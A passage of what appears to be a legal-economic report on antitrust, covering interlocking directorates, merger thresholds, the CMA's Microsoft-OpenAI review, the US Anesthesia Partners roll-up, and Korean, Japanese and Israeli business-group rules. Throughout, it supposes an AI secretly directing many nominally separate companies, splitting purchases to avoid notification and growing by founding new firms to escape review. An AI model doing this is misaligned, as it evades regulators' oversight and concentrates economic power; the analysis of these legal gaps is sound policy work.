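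The case may also lose its leading plaintiff. *Paxton dropping suits as he prepares to leave office* (Klibanoff, Runnels and colleagues, 2026) reports that Ken Paxton, the Texas attorney general who brought the case, has been withdrawing high-profile lawsuits before leaving office, and that his elected successor, Nathan Johnson, intends to review all of them. *Democrat Nathan Johnson inherits GOP legal machine as Texas AG* (Klibanoff, 2026) adds that Johnson will look at cases he considers politicized. It is unclear whether this case will survive, though the other states could presumably continue without Texas.

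Fund managers have reason to be careful in any event. Law360's *SEC Says Climate-Tied Investor Actions May Pose Legal Risk* describes a U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission report on investors who helped elect environmentally minded directors at ExxonMobil. The commission warned that investors who join forces to influence companies could attract more scrutiny.

### One person on two boards

A director who sits on the boards of two competitors can read both companies' plans and vote on them, which is more direct influence than a shareholder has. Section 8 of the Clayton Act therefore bars any "person" from serving as a director or officer of two competing corporations at the same time, an arrangement lawyers call an interlocking directorate. The government doesn't have to show that the director passed on a secret or that anyone paid more, because holding both posts is itself illegal.

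In 2025 the ban applied only if each corporation had capital, surplus and undivided profits of more than about $51 million. It also exempts small overlaps, for example where the competing sales make up less than 2% of either company's total sales. Usually the only penalty is that the director has to resign from one of the boards.

Enforcers mostly neglected Section 8 until 2022, when the Justice Department announced that seven directors had resigned from the boards of five companies after it raised concerns. In 2023 the Federal Trade Commission stopped the private equity firm Quantum from taking a seat on the board of EQT, a rival natural gas producer, in the agency's first formal Section 8 case in about forty years. Enforcement has continued under the Trump administration. In 2025 three people who sat on the boards of both Sevita and Beacon, which provide care for people with disabilities,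 each gave up one of the seats after the commission objected.

An investment firm could try to get around the rule by putting one partner on the board of A and another on the board of B, so that no individual holds both posts. The agencies respond that the Clayton Act defines "person" to include corporations. A corporation can attend a board meeting only through an individual, so if both partners are there as the firm's deputies, the firm itself is serving on both boards. Some of the directors who resigned in 2022 represented the same investor, Thoma Bravo, at two competing software companies. Courts have rarely ruled on this theory, although in 2003 a federal judge in New York let a claim based on it proceed against the investment firm Oaktree, in a case about rival cinema chains.

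### Whether an AI is a "person" under Section 8

No court has decided whether Section 8 applies to an AI system that advises several competing boards or acts for them, so any answer must be inferred from the statute's text and the cases on deputies. Section 8 probably does not apply, because software is not a "person" under the Clayton Act, just as it is not one under the Sherman Act. Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, requires every director to be a natural person, so an AI could not lawfully hold a board seat there anyway.

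Advising two competing boards would not violate Section 8 even if the AI were a person, because the section covers only people who serve as directors or officers. Law firms and consultants advise competing boards all the time. If the directors approve whatever the AI sends them, a judge might be tempted to apply Section 8 anyway, since the AI would then have everything that makes a shared director dangerous, including knowledge of both companies' plans and, in effect, a vote on both boards. But the judge would have to stretch the meaning of both "person" and "serve" to do so.

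The theory about deputies offers a better route. If a company operates the AI and chooses the directors who follow it, that company counts as a person, and the directors look very much like its deputies. The agencies could pursue the company as they would a private equity firm. The theory would fail where each owner picked a director and switched on the AI without the operator's involvement. It also would not reach small businesses such as single petrol stations, which are far below the size threshold.

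Section 8 would still apply if a network carelessly had one accountant sign as director for two large competing hauliers. The accountant would break the law whether or not an AI wrote the instructions. But the companies could comply by appointing a second accountant, who could sign the same instructions.

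## Microsoft–OpenAI and US Anesthesia Partners: what merger review treats as control

Section 8 of the Clayton Act restricts who may hold a post at two competing companies. Merger review concerns who controls a company, and in Europe and Britain somebody can gain control without holding a post or owning most of the shares. Merger review therefore seems well suited to companies directed by one AI. But an authority needs a deal to review, and it usually hears only about large ones.

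### How a deal comes under review

A deal normally has to meet two conditions before an authority can review it. Somebody must gain control of a business, and the business or the price must be large enough. (American law is less strict on the first point, since a purchase of shares or assets can be enough without control.)

Cleary Gottlieb's *2026 HSR Thresholds Announced* (2026) lists $133.9 million as the minimum size of deal that parties must report in the United States in 2026. Parties to a deal above $535.5 million must notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department before completing it, unless an exemption applies. Between the two figures, they must notify only if one side has annual sales or assets of at least $26.8 million and the other at least $267.8 million.

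Morrison Foerster (2026) explains that the threshold applies to everything the buyer will hold in the target after the deal, so buying a company in stages doesn't avoid it. But the buyer doesn't have to add together purchases of different companies from unrelated sellers. It could buy a hundred companies with different owners for $100 million each, spending $10 billion in total, without notifying anyone.

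To identify the buyer, the parties trace ownership upwards until they reach the "ultimate parent entity", a person or organisation that nobody else controls. Controlling a corporation here means holding at least half its voting shares or having a contractual right to choose at least half its directors. The rules combine the holdings of spouses and their young children.

The notification rules don't combine the holdings of people who obey the same AI. Suppose five of the hundred AI-run companies each buy a fifth of a haulier worth $500 million. Each pays $100 million and has a different ultimate parent, namely its registered owner, so none has to notify the deal, although a single buyer of the whole haulier would have to. The American authorities can disregard any arrangement used to avoid notification, which would help if the AI's logs showed that it had split the purchase for that reason.

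The European Union's merger regulation defines control more loosely. Control means being able to exercise "decisive influence" over a company through rights, contracts or any other means, and the change of control has to be lasting. A shareholder with 30% may have decisive influence if the other shares are so scattered that it wins every vote. A contract that put the firm operating an AI in charge of running a company might also qualify. However, the main size test requires the firms to have combined worldwide sales of more than €5 billion, and at least two of them to have EU sales of more than €250 million each, which is far more than any dental clinic has.

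Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) recognises three levels of control over a company. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) defines the lowest, material influence, as the ability to influence the company's policy, for example by vetoing proposals. Policy means how the company behaves in the market, including its strategy. The next level, de facto control, is the ability to determine that policy, and the highest is a controlling interest, usually a majority of the votes. Moving up a level counts as a new change of control, which the CMA can review if the deal is large enough.

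British law has several size tests. Since January 2025, the CMA has been able to review a deal if the target's British sales exceed £100 million, up from £70 million, or if the two firms together supply at least a quarter of some product. A new test covers deals in which one firm has a third of a market and British sales of more than £350 million, even if the two don't compete.

### Microsoft and OpenAI

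On 17 November 2023, the board of the non-profit that controlled OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. Two days later Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, announced it had hired him, and then offered a job to anyone at OpenAI who wanted one. Most of the staff threatened to leave. On 21 November, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) began investigating in December because it suspected Microsoft had moved from influencing OpenAI to controlling it.

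Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI, but its formal rights were modest. It could not appoint a director, and its voting rights mostly covered standard investor protections. It had a non-voting observer on the non-profit's board for a few months and gave that up in July 2024. The CMA nevertheless found internal documents showing that Microsoft had used its position as the main funder to exert considerable influence over OpenAI's commercial policy. The published decision redacts most of the details. OpenAI's dependence on Microsoft's funding weakened in October 2024, when it raised $6.6 billion, much of it from other investors.

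Computing capacity gave Microsoft more influence over OpenAI. OpenAI needs enormous amounts of it to train and run its models, and for years could buy it only from Microsoft. The CMA concluded that Microsoft could use this dependence to put significant pressure on OpenAI. In January 2025, the two companies relaxed the arrangement so that OpenAI could build data centres with other partners. Microsoft kept a right of first refusal over new capacity and remained the only supplier for the service through which other businesses use OpenAI's models.

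Microsoft also had an exclusive licence to most of OpenAI's technology. In 2023, OpenAI asked Microsoft about a planned collaboration with a company whose software competed with a Microsoft product, and the collaboration didn't go ahead. But OpenAI made a deal with Apple and launched a version of ChatGPT aimed at Microsoft's business customers.

The CMA decided that Microsoft had influenced the events that prompted the inquiry but hadn't driven them. OpenAI's board gave Microsoft less than an hour's notice of Altman's dismissal. Altman might not have returned without Microsoft's support, but OpenAI's executives and staff had organised the petition that pressured the board.

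In March 2025, the CMA concluded that Microsoft had a high degree of material influence over OpenAI but could not determine its policy. OpenAI had found other investors, suppliers and customers, sometimes against Microsoft's interests. So there had been no change of control since 2019, and the CMA had no power to review the partnership.

The CMA had no power to review the 2019 change either. It must act within four months of a completed merger or of learning the material facts, whichever is later. When Microsoft first invested, OpenAI sold nothing in Britain and the CMA saw no reason to investigate. OpenAI at first told the CMA that Microsoft had no material influence, but Microsoft acknowledged during the inquiry that it had had such influence since 2019. The acknowledgement did Microsoft little harm, because it placed the change of control outside the time limit.

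Critics suspected that politics had influenced the CMA's decision. TechRadar's *UK regulator clears Microsoft’s $13bn deal with OpenAI after lengthy delay* quotes Rosa Curling of the campaign group Foxglove, who called the decision a sign that large technology companies had persuaded the prime minister to weaken the regulator. Six weeks earlier, the government had replaced the CMA's chairman with a former head of Amazon's British business. The law firm Macfarlanes wondered why a question about jurisdiction had taken fifteen months, but noted that the CMA had examined large volumes of internal documents and that the partnership kept changing. Joel Bamford, who signed the decision, warned that it did not mean the partnership was free of competition concerns, according to ITPro's *The CMA just dropped its probe into the Microsoft–OpenAI deal*.

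The reasoning seems sound on the evidence the CMA published, but the timing is awkward because the CMA relied particularly on the new computing arrangements, which the companies announced six weeks before the decision. Companies under investigation can evidently loosen their ties just enough to stay below the threshold for control, and the CMA admits that there is no "bright line" marking it.

### Would the British test cover an AI?

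The CMA's method would work quite well on companies under central direction. To find out whether Microsoft controlled OpenAI, the CMA looked for occasions when OpenAI had acted independently of Microsoft. If an investigator looked for occasions when the owners of the hundred companies had overruled the AI, they would find none. The AI can determine the companies' policy, which is how de facto control is defined.

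The CMA would still have to identify who acquired this control. If a company operates the AI, that company is the obvious candidate. British law also treats people who act together to control a company as one person, which might allow the CMA to treat the registered owners as a single acquirer. But owners who don't know of one another are hardly acting together.

It would also need a date on which influence became control, and there might be no contract to mark one. An owner might begin by asking the AI for advice, accept most of it a year later and sign everything the year after that. Secrecy would not protect the AI, because the four-month period doesn't begin until somebody tells the CMA the material facts or they become public.

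A shared supplier's position is closer to Microsoft's. The CMA treats a computing agreement as a possible source of control if it makes one company dependent on another, and a company could depend on its model provider in the same way. If a provider could cut off a freight company's only means of planning routes, and used that threat to affect the company's prices, it would plausibly have material influence. Companies run by separate copies of a model that act alike don't raise this problem unless the provider uses its position, because the owner of one copy has no say over a company that runs another copy.

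### US Anesthesia Partners

In the American case, the private equity firm Welsh Carson founded US Anesthesia Partners in 2012 and helped to build it into a dominant company through small purchases, a strategy known as a roll-up. Hospitals can't operate without anesthesiologists, and patients rarely choose their own. A group that covers most of a city's hospitals can therefore demand high rates from health insurers, who can't easily leave it out of their networks.

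The FTC's September 2023 *Complaint for Injunctive and Other Equitable Relief* lists four purchases by US Anesthesia Partners in Houston, at least seven in Dallas and four more in other Texas cities. In Houston, the first purchase gave the company nearly 40% of hospital anesthesia cases, and the later ones raised its share to about 60%. In Dallas, at least fifteen small groups had handled 60% of cases in 2013. Ten years later, US Anesthesia Partners alone handled 57% and was six times larger than the next group.

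After each purchase, according to the FTC, US Anesthesia Partners raised the new group's rates to its own, which were often much higher, so the same doctors cost more. The insurer United had tried to keep one Dallas group independent by paying it a higher rate, but US Anesthesia Partners bought the group about six months later and raised the rate again. The FTC also alleged that the company billed insurers at its own rates for work by groups that had stayed independent, and that a large competitor had agreed to stay out of the company's territory.

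One of the Dallas purchases involved only nine doctors, and another only seven. The law firm Hunton notes that some of the groups had less than 1% of their market, and that the parties probably never notified the authorities of many of the deals.

An authority that reviews such purchases one at a time can miss the harm, even if it hears of them all. Suppose a firm with 50% of a market buys twenty rivals with 0.5% each. Each purchase adds less than 60 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, and under their guidelines the American authorities presume harm in a concentrated market only when the increase exceeds 100. Together, the twenty purchases add 1,095 points (60² − 50² − 20 × 0.5²). The authorities therefore said in their 2023 guidelines that they might examine a series of purchases as a whole, and the FTC takes that approach in its case against US Anesthesia Partners.

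A deal can be unlawful even without a notification. Section 7 of the Clayton Act applies to deals of any size, and Goodwin (2024), another law firm, warned buyers that purchases below the notification threshold still carried antitrust risk.

### The investor behind the purchases

Welsh Carson initially owned 50.2% of US Anesthesia Partners, but its stake fell to 44.8% as the company paid for new groups partly in shares. The FTC's *Complaint* against Welsh Carson quotes the firm's statement that it kept control "in all practical respects", including through its power to elect most of the directors. Welsh Carson sold part of its stake in 2017 and became a clear minority investor.

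In May 2024, a federal judge in Houston dismissed Welsh Carson from the case. The FTC had sued under a provision that covers only present or imminent violations, not conduct that ended long ago (Barrera, Racowski and Kully, 2024, *Private Equity Firm Welsh Carson Dismissed from FTC Antitrust Action*). By then, Welsh Carson held two of the fourteen board seats (Nigro, Asker and colleagues, 2024). The judge did not regard the money it was still earning from the purchases as a continuing violation in itself.

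The judge allowed the case against US Anesthesia Partners to continue. According to the National Law Review, he accepted that the company's continued ownership of at least fifteen groups might be an ongoing violation, even though it had bought the first more than a decade earlier. This gives American authorities much more time than the CMA had with Microsoft. If they discovered an AI's purchases years later, they could still ask a court to undo them.

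The ruling on the investor would matter less for an AI that still directed every company it had bought, because the AI would have far more current influence than Welsh Carson had with its two board seats. The ruling would be more useful to somebody who set up the network, told the AI to expand it and then sold their stake.

The FTC prepared a second case against Welsh Carson, before its own administrative court, and announced a settlement in January 2025 (FTC, 2025). Welsh Carson paid no penalty, but it had to freeze its investment in US Anesthesia Partners and limit itself to one board seat, other than the chair, according to Fierce Healthcare's *FTC reaches tentative deal in anesthesiology 'roll-up scheme' litigation*. It also needs the FTC's approval for some future investments and must report on its compliance. The order lasts ten years.

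US Anesthesia Partners reached its own preliminary settlement in April 2026. The terms are confidential, but the FTC said they would "restore a competitive market structure", which suggests that the company will have to give up some of its groups. In the company's *USAP Reaches Agreement in Principle with Federal Trade Commission* (2026), its chairman maintained that USAP had strong defences and had operated responsibly. In its *Order on Motion for Stay* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas paused the case until 18 November 2026 so that the company could carry out the agreement. A final order requires an FTC vote and the court's approval.

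Private plaintiffs are pursuing a separate suit over the same purchases. *Antitrust case against USAP paused amid settlement talks* (Becker's ASC Review) gives the trial date as January 2028, more than fifteen years after the first purchase. If the FTC is right, patients and insurers have been paying the higher rates in the meantime, so the ability to challenge purchases years later under American law is a weak substitute for stopping them as they happen.

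### Small deals in Europe

The European Commission tried to stop one such deal in advance and lost. Illumina, an American maker of gene-sequencing machines, agreed in 2020 to buy Grail, which was developing a blood test for cancer. Grail had no sales in Europe, so the deal met neither the EU's merger review thresholds nor those of any member country. The Commission encouraged national authorities to refer the deal to it anyway, under an article that lawmakers had written mainly for countries without their own merger laws. France referred it, and the Commission blocked the deal in 2022.

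The European Court of Justice ruled in September 2024 that a country with its own merger law can't refer a deal to the European Commission if it has no power to review the deal. The judges thought companies needed to be able to tell in advance whether they had to notify a deal. That concern is reasonable, but the ruling leaves the Commission dependent on what each country's law allows. Some countries, including Italy and Denmark, let their authorities call in deals below the normal thresholds. Italy used this power in 2024 to refer the chipmaker Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, an AI software company, to the Commission, which approved it. Nvidia challenged the referral in court.

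In the EU, an authority can still use the older rules on abuse of dominance against a purchase that nobody reviewed beforehand. The European Court of Justice held this in the 2023 *Towercast* case, about a French television transmission company that had bought a rival. The buyer must already be dominant, and the purchase must substantially impede competition. The rule could have been useful against something like the later purchases in Houston, but not against an AI with a small share of many markets.

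In the US, the FTC introduced a longer notification form in February 2025 that asks companies for more information about their deals. Faegre Drinker's *New HSR Act Size-of-Transaction Increasing to $133.9 Million* (2026) reported in January that the form took companies significantly more time and resources to complete. A longer form makes hidden links between companies easier to find, but only when a deal is big enough to require one.

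### Companies that nobody bought

All of these rules apply only when somebody acquires an existing business. If an AI has its owners register new companies, rent premises and hire staff, there is no merger to review. The same is true of a company that grows by winning customers. This is the largest gap in merger law. An AI is most likely to build a network by starting new companies, because that requires no seller and attracts little attention.

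Suppose an AI runs one dental clinic, and a clinic earns enough in three years to open another. If each new clinic does equally well, there will be 32 after fifteen years and 1,024 after thirty. Each could have a different registered owner, and no authority would have had a transaction to examine.

Lawmakers left this gap deliberately, because starting a company adds a competitor instead of removing one, as an acquisition does. If Welsh Carson had set up new groups of anesthesiologists in Houston, insurers would have had more choice and probably lower rates. The firm bought existing groups because they held exclusive contracts with hospitals, which a newcomer would have struggled to win. Such barriers make it slow or impossible to grow without acquisitions in some markets, which has limited how far one owner can expand that way.

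AI weakens that limit because it makes management easy to copy. A human founder who opens a thirtieth clinic has to find a thirtieth manager, but an AI can start another copy of itself that already knows everything the others have learned about running a clinic. The CMA has stretched merger law to cover something similar among humans. In 2024 it decided that Microsoft had entered a merger it could review by hiring most of the staff of the AI company Inflection and licensing its technology, though it cleared the deal. But Microsoft took those people from another business, while an AI that copies itself takes nothing from any other business.

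The usual defence of internal growth also concerns one market at a time. If the AI's 32 clinics are each in a different town, they add to aggregate concentration without reducing competition in any town.

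## South Korea's business group rules: limits on economic power across many markets

South Korea adds up the assets of companies under common control, regardless of which markets they are in or whether their controller bought or founded them. An AI's dental clinics in 32 towns could therefore count as one business group, even though merger law would never have applied to them. Japan and Israel have laws with a similar purpose. All three countries wrote these rules because a few families had come to direct much of the economy. An authority can usually apply the rules without showing that a group dominates a market or has raised a price.

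### How the Korean commission designates a group

South Korea's big family-run groups, the chaebol, include Samsung, Hyundai and LG. They expanded from the 1960s with cheap, government-directed credit, and by the 1980s each was in dozens of unrelated industries. In 1986 lawmakers added rules on business groups to the country's competition statute, the *Monopoly Regulation and Fair Trade Act*. The Act's purposes now include preventing "excessive concentration of economic power" as well as the abuse of dominance.

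Each spring the Korea Fair Trade Commission (KFTC) publishes a list of business groups with total assets of at least 5 trillion won, or about $3.39 billion at the exchange rate in The Star's *Brother's involvement opens door for tighter scrutiny of Coupang* (2026). Stricter rules apply to groups whose assets reach 0.5% of the country's GDP, now roughly 12 trillion won. The 2026 list has 102 groups, up from 92 a year earlier, and 47 of them face the stricter rules, according to MLex's *South Korea raises number of large business groups, changes Coupang 'same person'* (2026).

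The Act defines a business group as the companies whose business the "same person", who can be a human being or a company, controls in fact. The *Enforcement Decree of the Monopoly Regulation and Fair Trade Act* sets out two tests of control. A company belongs to the group if the same person, together with relatives, employees and other connected parties, is its largest investor and holds at least 30% of its voting shares. It also belongs if the same person has a dominant influence over its management, for example by choosing half its executives or steering its major decisions. Unusual dealings or exchanges of staff with other group companies can also count.

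Under the Act, the first test depends on who actually owns the shares, whatever name is on the register, so a controller can't take companies out of the group by registering their shares in friends' names. The second test doesn't require any shares.

A hundred companies would need assets averaging 50 billion won, about $34 million, to reach the lower threshold. Petrol stations and dental clinics are much smaller than that, so the AI-run companies might well stay off the list until there were thousands of them.

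### What a designated group may not do

Most of the duties make sense only once you know how the founding families kept control. Suppose a founder owns 10% of company A. A owns 40% of B, B owns 40% of C, and C owns 25% of A. If small investors hold the rest, the founder controls A, and through A the other two. C then votes its 25% of A as he wishes, so his control of A is much safer than it would be with his 10% stake alone. But his indirect share of C's profits is only about 1.7% (0.4 × 0.4 × 10.4%, because C's stake in A raises his true interest in A slightly above 10%). If he shifts €100 of profit from C to a private company he owns outright, he loses about €1.70 and gains €100.

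In groups that face the stricter rules, the Act therefore forbids two companies to own each other's shares and bans new loops like this one. With some exceptions, a non-financial company may not guarantee an affiliate's debts, because guarantees let weak companies borrow on healthy ones' credit and can make the whole group fail when one company does. Insurers and other financial companies in the group generally may not vote their shares in affiliates. They may vote on a few matters, such as appointing executives of a listed affiliate, but the group's connected shareholders may then together cast no more than 15% of the votes.

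The rules on internal dealing and disclosure cover every group on the list. A company's board must approve any large deal in money, shares, property or goods with a related party in advance and then publish it. Groups must disclose their shareholdings, debt guarantees and dealings with related parties. They may not pass unfair benefits to companies in which the controlling family has a large stake, a ban meant to stop the founder in the example from taking the €100.

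Designation also affects other parts of competition law. When the KFTC decides whether a company is dominant, it treats the company and its affiliates as one firm, which settles the question American courts argued over in *Copperweld*. Merger law is also stricter for large companies. If one of them buys a company in a market where small and medium-sized businesses have at least two thirds of the sales, the Act presumes harm once the deal gives it a 5% share, a level that would be unlikely to concern an American court.

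But these rules do not cap a group's size. A designated group may own any share of the Korean economy, provided it links its companies in permitted ways and reports what it does.

### Coupang: finding the person in charge

Coupang is South Korea's largest online retailer. An American company, Coupang Inc., owns all of the Korean business, and its founder, Bom Kim, holds most of the votes in Coupang Inc. through special shares. From 2021 to 2025 the KFTC nevertheless named Coupang Inc. rather than Kim as the "same person", which spared him the personal duties.

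As an exception, the rules allow a corporation to be treated as a group's controller instead of an individual. Asia Business Daily's *KFTC Changes “Same Person” for the First Time in 5 Years* (2026) lists four conditions. The group must contain the same companies whether its controller is the individual or the corporation. The individual may not invest directly in Korean affiliates below the top company. Relatives may not invest in the affiliates or help run them. The family and the affiliates may not lend to each other or guarantee each other's debts.

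The third condition became a problem because of Kim's younger brother, Kim Yoo-seok, a vice president at Coupang. After a huge leak of customers' data in 2025, a parliamentary hearing produced a report that he was helping to run the company, and KFTC officials inspected Coupang's headquarters. They found that he had chaired hundreds of meetings on logistics and delivery and called in the head of Coupang's delivery company to go over its weekly results. In April 2026 the KFTC named Bom Kim as the same person instead.

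Coupang replied that the brother was not an executive in the legal sense and that the family had no way to siphon off profits because it owned no shares in the Korean companies. A KFTC director said in Financial News' *Brother Kim Yu-seok was deemed to have exerted influence* (2026) that officials had considered whether he actually had influence, rather than only his title and pay. In some affiliates he had a higher grade than the chief executive.

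Coupang has a fair point that the exception was meant to excuse groups where the family could not enrich itself. The KFTC sees a broader purpose. Asia Business Daily's *Yuseok Kim’s Managerial Control Confirmed… Exception Requirements Not Met* (2026) quotes its view that whoever actually controls a group should also bear the responsibility for it. Financial News' *Coupang and KFTC Clash in Court Over Designating Bom Kim* (2026) reports that at a hearing in June, the KFTC's lawyer argued that naming a human being is the legal principle and that the agency has broad discretion over whom to name. Coupang complained that it had had too little chance to respond, and that Kim would risk criminal punishment if he failed to hand over information about his relatives.

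On 14 July, the Seoul High Court suspended the designation of Bom Kim as Coupang's controller until 30 days after the ruling in the main case (Park, 2026, *Court suspends FTC order naming Coupang founder Bom Kim as controller*). The judges saw an urgent need to prevent irreparable harm to Coupang and Kim, and no sign that a delay would seriously affect the public. They have not yet decided whether the designation was lawful. According to The Investor (2026), they also treated the KFTC's request for documents as an official act that courts can review, so a controller can challenge the request as well as the designation.

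The KFTC's method would work on companies directed by an AI, much as the CMA's would, but officials were slow to use it at Coupang. The KFTC designates groups based on what the companies submit, and it looked into the brother's role only after somebody reported him. It also knew which companies to examine, because nobody doubted that they belonged to the same group.

### Did the Korean rules reduce concentration?

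The rules have changed how the groups are structured. The thirty largest had guaranteed about 63 trillion won of their affiliates' debts in 1998, when lawmakers banned new guarantees after the Asian financial crisis. By 2023 the figure for the groups under the stricter rules was below 1 trillion won, though some groups had turned to derivatives that work much like guarantees. Ownership loops have also nearly disappeared. The KFTC counted 282 in 2017 and 41 a year later. The law had banned only new loops, so the drop was partly due to political pressure and the groups' own reorganisations.

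Families still control their business groups with very little of their own money. In 2024 they owned about 3.5% of the shares in their groups' companies, while the companies themselves owned about 55%. Many groups have replaced their circular shareholdings with holding companies, which the law allows if they own at least 30% of each listed subsidiary and 50% of each unlisted one.

The groups have also kept growing. The 60 groups on the 2018 list had combined assets of just under 2,000 trillion won, and the 92 on the 2025 list had about 3,300 trillion. That is an increase of roughly two thirds, while the economy grew by about a third in won terms. The comparison exaggerates the change, because the 5 trillion won threshold dates from 2008 and ordinary growth pushes more groups over it every year. Still, it's hard to find any sign in these figures that the rules have made big groups a smaller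 part of the economy.

South Korea once tried to limit expansion directly. From 1987, with a break after the financial crisis, it capped the share of net assets that a company in a large group could invest in other companies. The cap was 40% at first and 25% for most of the later period. Business groups complained that it blocked sensible investments as well as empire-building, and the government abolished it in 2009.

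Employers make the same objection to the rules that remain. A company takes on a batch of new duties the day it crosses a threshold, which gives it a reason to stop growing or to split up first. In 2016, for example, the internet company Kakao reached 5 trillion won in assets and came under the same restrictions as Samsung, which was nearly seventy times its size. Within months the government doubled the threshold for the stricter rules. At a 2022 forum of the Korea Chamber of Commerce and Industry, reported by Asia Business Daily, critics added that the law exposes the "same person" to criminal penalties without defining the term.

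The objection is right that companies have an incentive to stay below the threshold, but the strength of that incentive is unclear because nobody can count the companies that chose not to cross it. Many companies cross it anyway, since the list of designated groups grew by ten in 2026.

### Japan: dissolving the zaibatsu

Under foreign occupation, Japan went much further than South Korea in limiting the power of business groups. Before 1945, family holding companies called zaibatsu controlled banks, mines, shipyards and trading houses. The four largest, Mitsui, Mitsubishi, Sumitomo and Yasuda, held 10% of the paid-in capital of all Japanese companies in 1937 and almost 25% by the end of the war. The American-led occupation blamed them for supporting militarism and wanted to disperse their power for political reasons, with little concern for consumer prices.

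A liquidation commission took over the shares held by 83 holding companies and the leading families, and sold them to the public, with employees among those given priority. The families received government bonds that inflation soon made almost worthless. The occupation also removed senior managers. It broke the trading houses of Mitsui and Mitsubishi into well over a hundred companies each, and barred any successor from employing more than a hundred former employees of either house. Unlike the American judges who broke up Standard Oil, the occupation changed the owners and dispersed the managers.

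Japan's 1947 law against excessive concentration was also meant to split up large operating companies. The authorities listed 325 companies in 1948 but ordered changes at only 18, as by then Washington wanted Japan to be an economically strong ally in the Cold War.

The Antimonopoly Act, also from 1947, was meant to make the dissolution permanent. Its Article 9 banned all holding companies. After the occupation ended, companies from the old groups stayed together by buying small stakes in one another, borrowing from the same bank and holding regular lunches for their presidents. The parts of Mitsubishi's trading house had merged again by 1954, and Mitsui's by 1959. These looser groups, the keiretsu, had no holding company or controlling family, so Article 9 didn't apply to them.

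Scholars disagree about how much the keiretsu coordinated. Yoshiro Miwa and Mark Ramseyer have argued that the keiretsu were largely a myth and that little coordination took place at the lunches. If that's right, the dissolution worked better than its critics thought. Either way, the founding families never regained control, and newcomers such as Sony and Honda grew up outside the old groups. The dissolution probably doesn't deserve all the credit, since war and inflation had ruined many of the rich anyway.

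By the 1990s Japanese businesses were arguing that the ban on holding companies kept them from reorganising, and that almost no other country had such a ban. In 1997 parliament relaxed Article 9 to allow holding companies unless they would cause an excessive concentration of economic power. A 2002 amendment applied the same limit to companies of every kind. Under the Japan Fair Trade Commission's guidelines, a group can break the rule if it has more than ¥15 trillion in assets and includes companies with assets of more than ¥300 billion each (around $2 billion) in at least five major industries. The guidelines also cover a giant bank that controls a large company outside finance, and groups with leading companies in several related industries.

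The Japanese rule comes closer than the Korean one to a limit on aggregate concentration, but its threshold is so high that it has had little visible effect. It also covers only power that a company gains by owning shares in other companies. It would not cover an AI that directs companies with unrelated owners, just as the original ban did not cover the keiretsu.

### Israel's 2013 law

In 2010 Israel's central bank reported that about twenty business groups, nearly all family-run, controlled a quarter of listed companies and half of the stock market's value. Mass protests over the cost of living followed in 2011, and in December 2013 parliament passed a law to reduce economic concentration.

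Many of the groups were pyramids, in which one listed company controls another, which controls a third. The law allows only two layers of listed companies and gave existing groups until 2019 to comply. It also bars anyone from controlling both a major financial company and a major company outside finance. Before the state sells an asset or grants certain licences, officials must consider how much of the whole economy the buyer or applicant already controls, even if it is new to that industry.

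The owners of the pyramids sold or merged companies. The Delek energy group, for instance, gave up control of the insurer Phoenix in 2019. But IDB, the biggest group, was already collapsing under its debts when the law passed, so the law explains only part of the decline in pyramids.

The licensing rule could be useful elsewhere because it makes a controller's total size relevant when the state allocates assets or licences. It would slow an AI only in industries that depend on those assets or licences, and only if officials knew which applicants the AI directed.

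### If the "same person" were an AI

The Korean test of dominant influence fits central direction well, because steering a company's major decisions can satisfy it even without shares. Treating an AI as the controller, which the Act calls the "same person", is harder. The Act's English translation divides same persons into companies and those that are "not a company", which doesn't strictly exclude software. But the same person has to file documents and can be prosecuted, so the KFTC would almost certainly name a human being or a company behind the AI, such as its operator.

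South Korea already applies these rules to some groups without a human controller. The steelmaker POSCO and the telephone company KT were once state-owned and now have scattered shareholders, so the KFTC names the company at the top of each group as the same person. The system can evidently also run for years with a same person who makes no decisions. Samsung's chairman, Lee Kun-hee, remained its same person for four years after a heart attack incapacitated him in 2014, until the KFTC named his son. The Act even excuses a same person from disclosure on grounds such as unconsciousness.

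The KFTC could do so at Samsung because it could tell from shareholdings which companies were in the group. A hundred companies, each with a separate owner, have no top company and no shares in each other. If the KFTC named one of the owners, the group would include only that owner's company, because the owner has no influence over the other ninety-nine. The rules would be even harder to apply to copies of an AI that act alike, since each copy influences only the company it runs.

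Lawmakers could fix part of this by defining a group as companies under common direction, even if nobody can identify who directs them. Most of the duties would still apply, because the bans on cross-shareholding and debt guarantees, and most of the disclosure rules, bind the member companies. The "same person" mainly has to supply information and disclose overseas holdings.

An AI could easily comply with many of those duties. Founders used loops and guarantees to control many companies with little money, and an AI needs neither if the owners follow its instructions. The rules on internal dealing would restrict it more, because it would have to publish large transfers between its companies and could not quietly move profits wherever it liked, but it could still grow lawfully. Even the investment cap that South Korea abolished in 2009 would not have slowed a network in which each new owner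 starts a company with borrowed money, since the cap applied only to what one company invested in another.

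## Daniel Crane's argument that antitrust will stop working

Lawmakers could close some of the gaps that the hundred AI-run companies expose, for instance by changing the definition of a business group. Daniel Crane, a law professor at the University of Michigan, doubts that such changes will be enough. In *Antitrust After the Coming Wave*, he argues that AI will undermine both the reasons for having competition law and the means of enforcing it.

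The phrase "coming wave" comes from Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, and covers AI together with robotics, synthetic biology, quantum computing, cheap energy and eventually nanotechnology. Crane argues that antitrust rests on four assumptions: markets reveal what people want and who can supply it most cheaply; competition gives firms a reason to serve customers well; an economy can run on many separate firms without losing much efficiency; and courts can catch and stop anticompetitive conduct. He expects all four to fail over years or decades, though he admits the forecast is speculative.

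### What prices reveal

Hayek's case against central planning was that no single mind could know enough, but Crane replies that Hayek was thinking of a human mind. Amazon has already patented a method of shipping goods before customers order them, and Disney has filmed test audiences with infrared cameras and used AI to work out from their faces whether they liked a film. If firms can find out directly what people want, prices become less important as a source of information. The AI only has to be better than the market, not perfect. Crane also expects firms to shape people's wants, so that there would no longer be a demand independent of firms for markets to reveal.

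Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, ask when central control beats local control. Think of a chain with two cafés. If each manager owns her café, she has more reason to learn what the neighbourhood likes, because she keeps some of the benefit even if she falls out with the chain. If headquarters owns both, it can coordinate them. Central ownership produces more in total whenever

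λ > 1 + 3α

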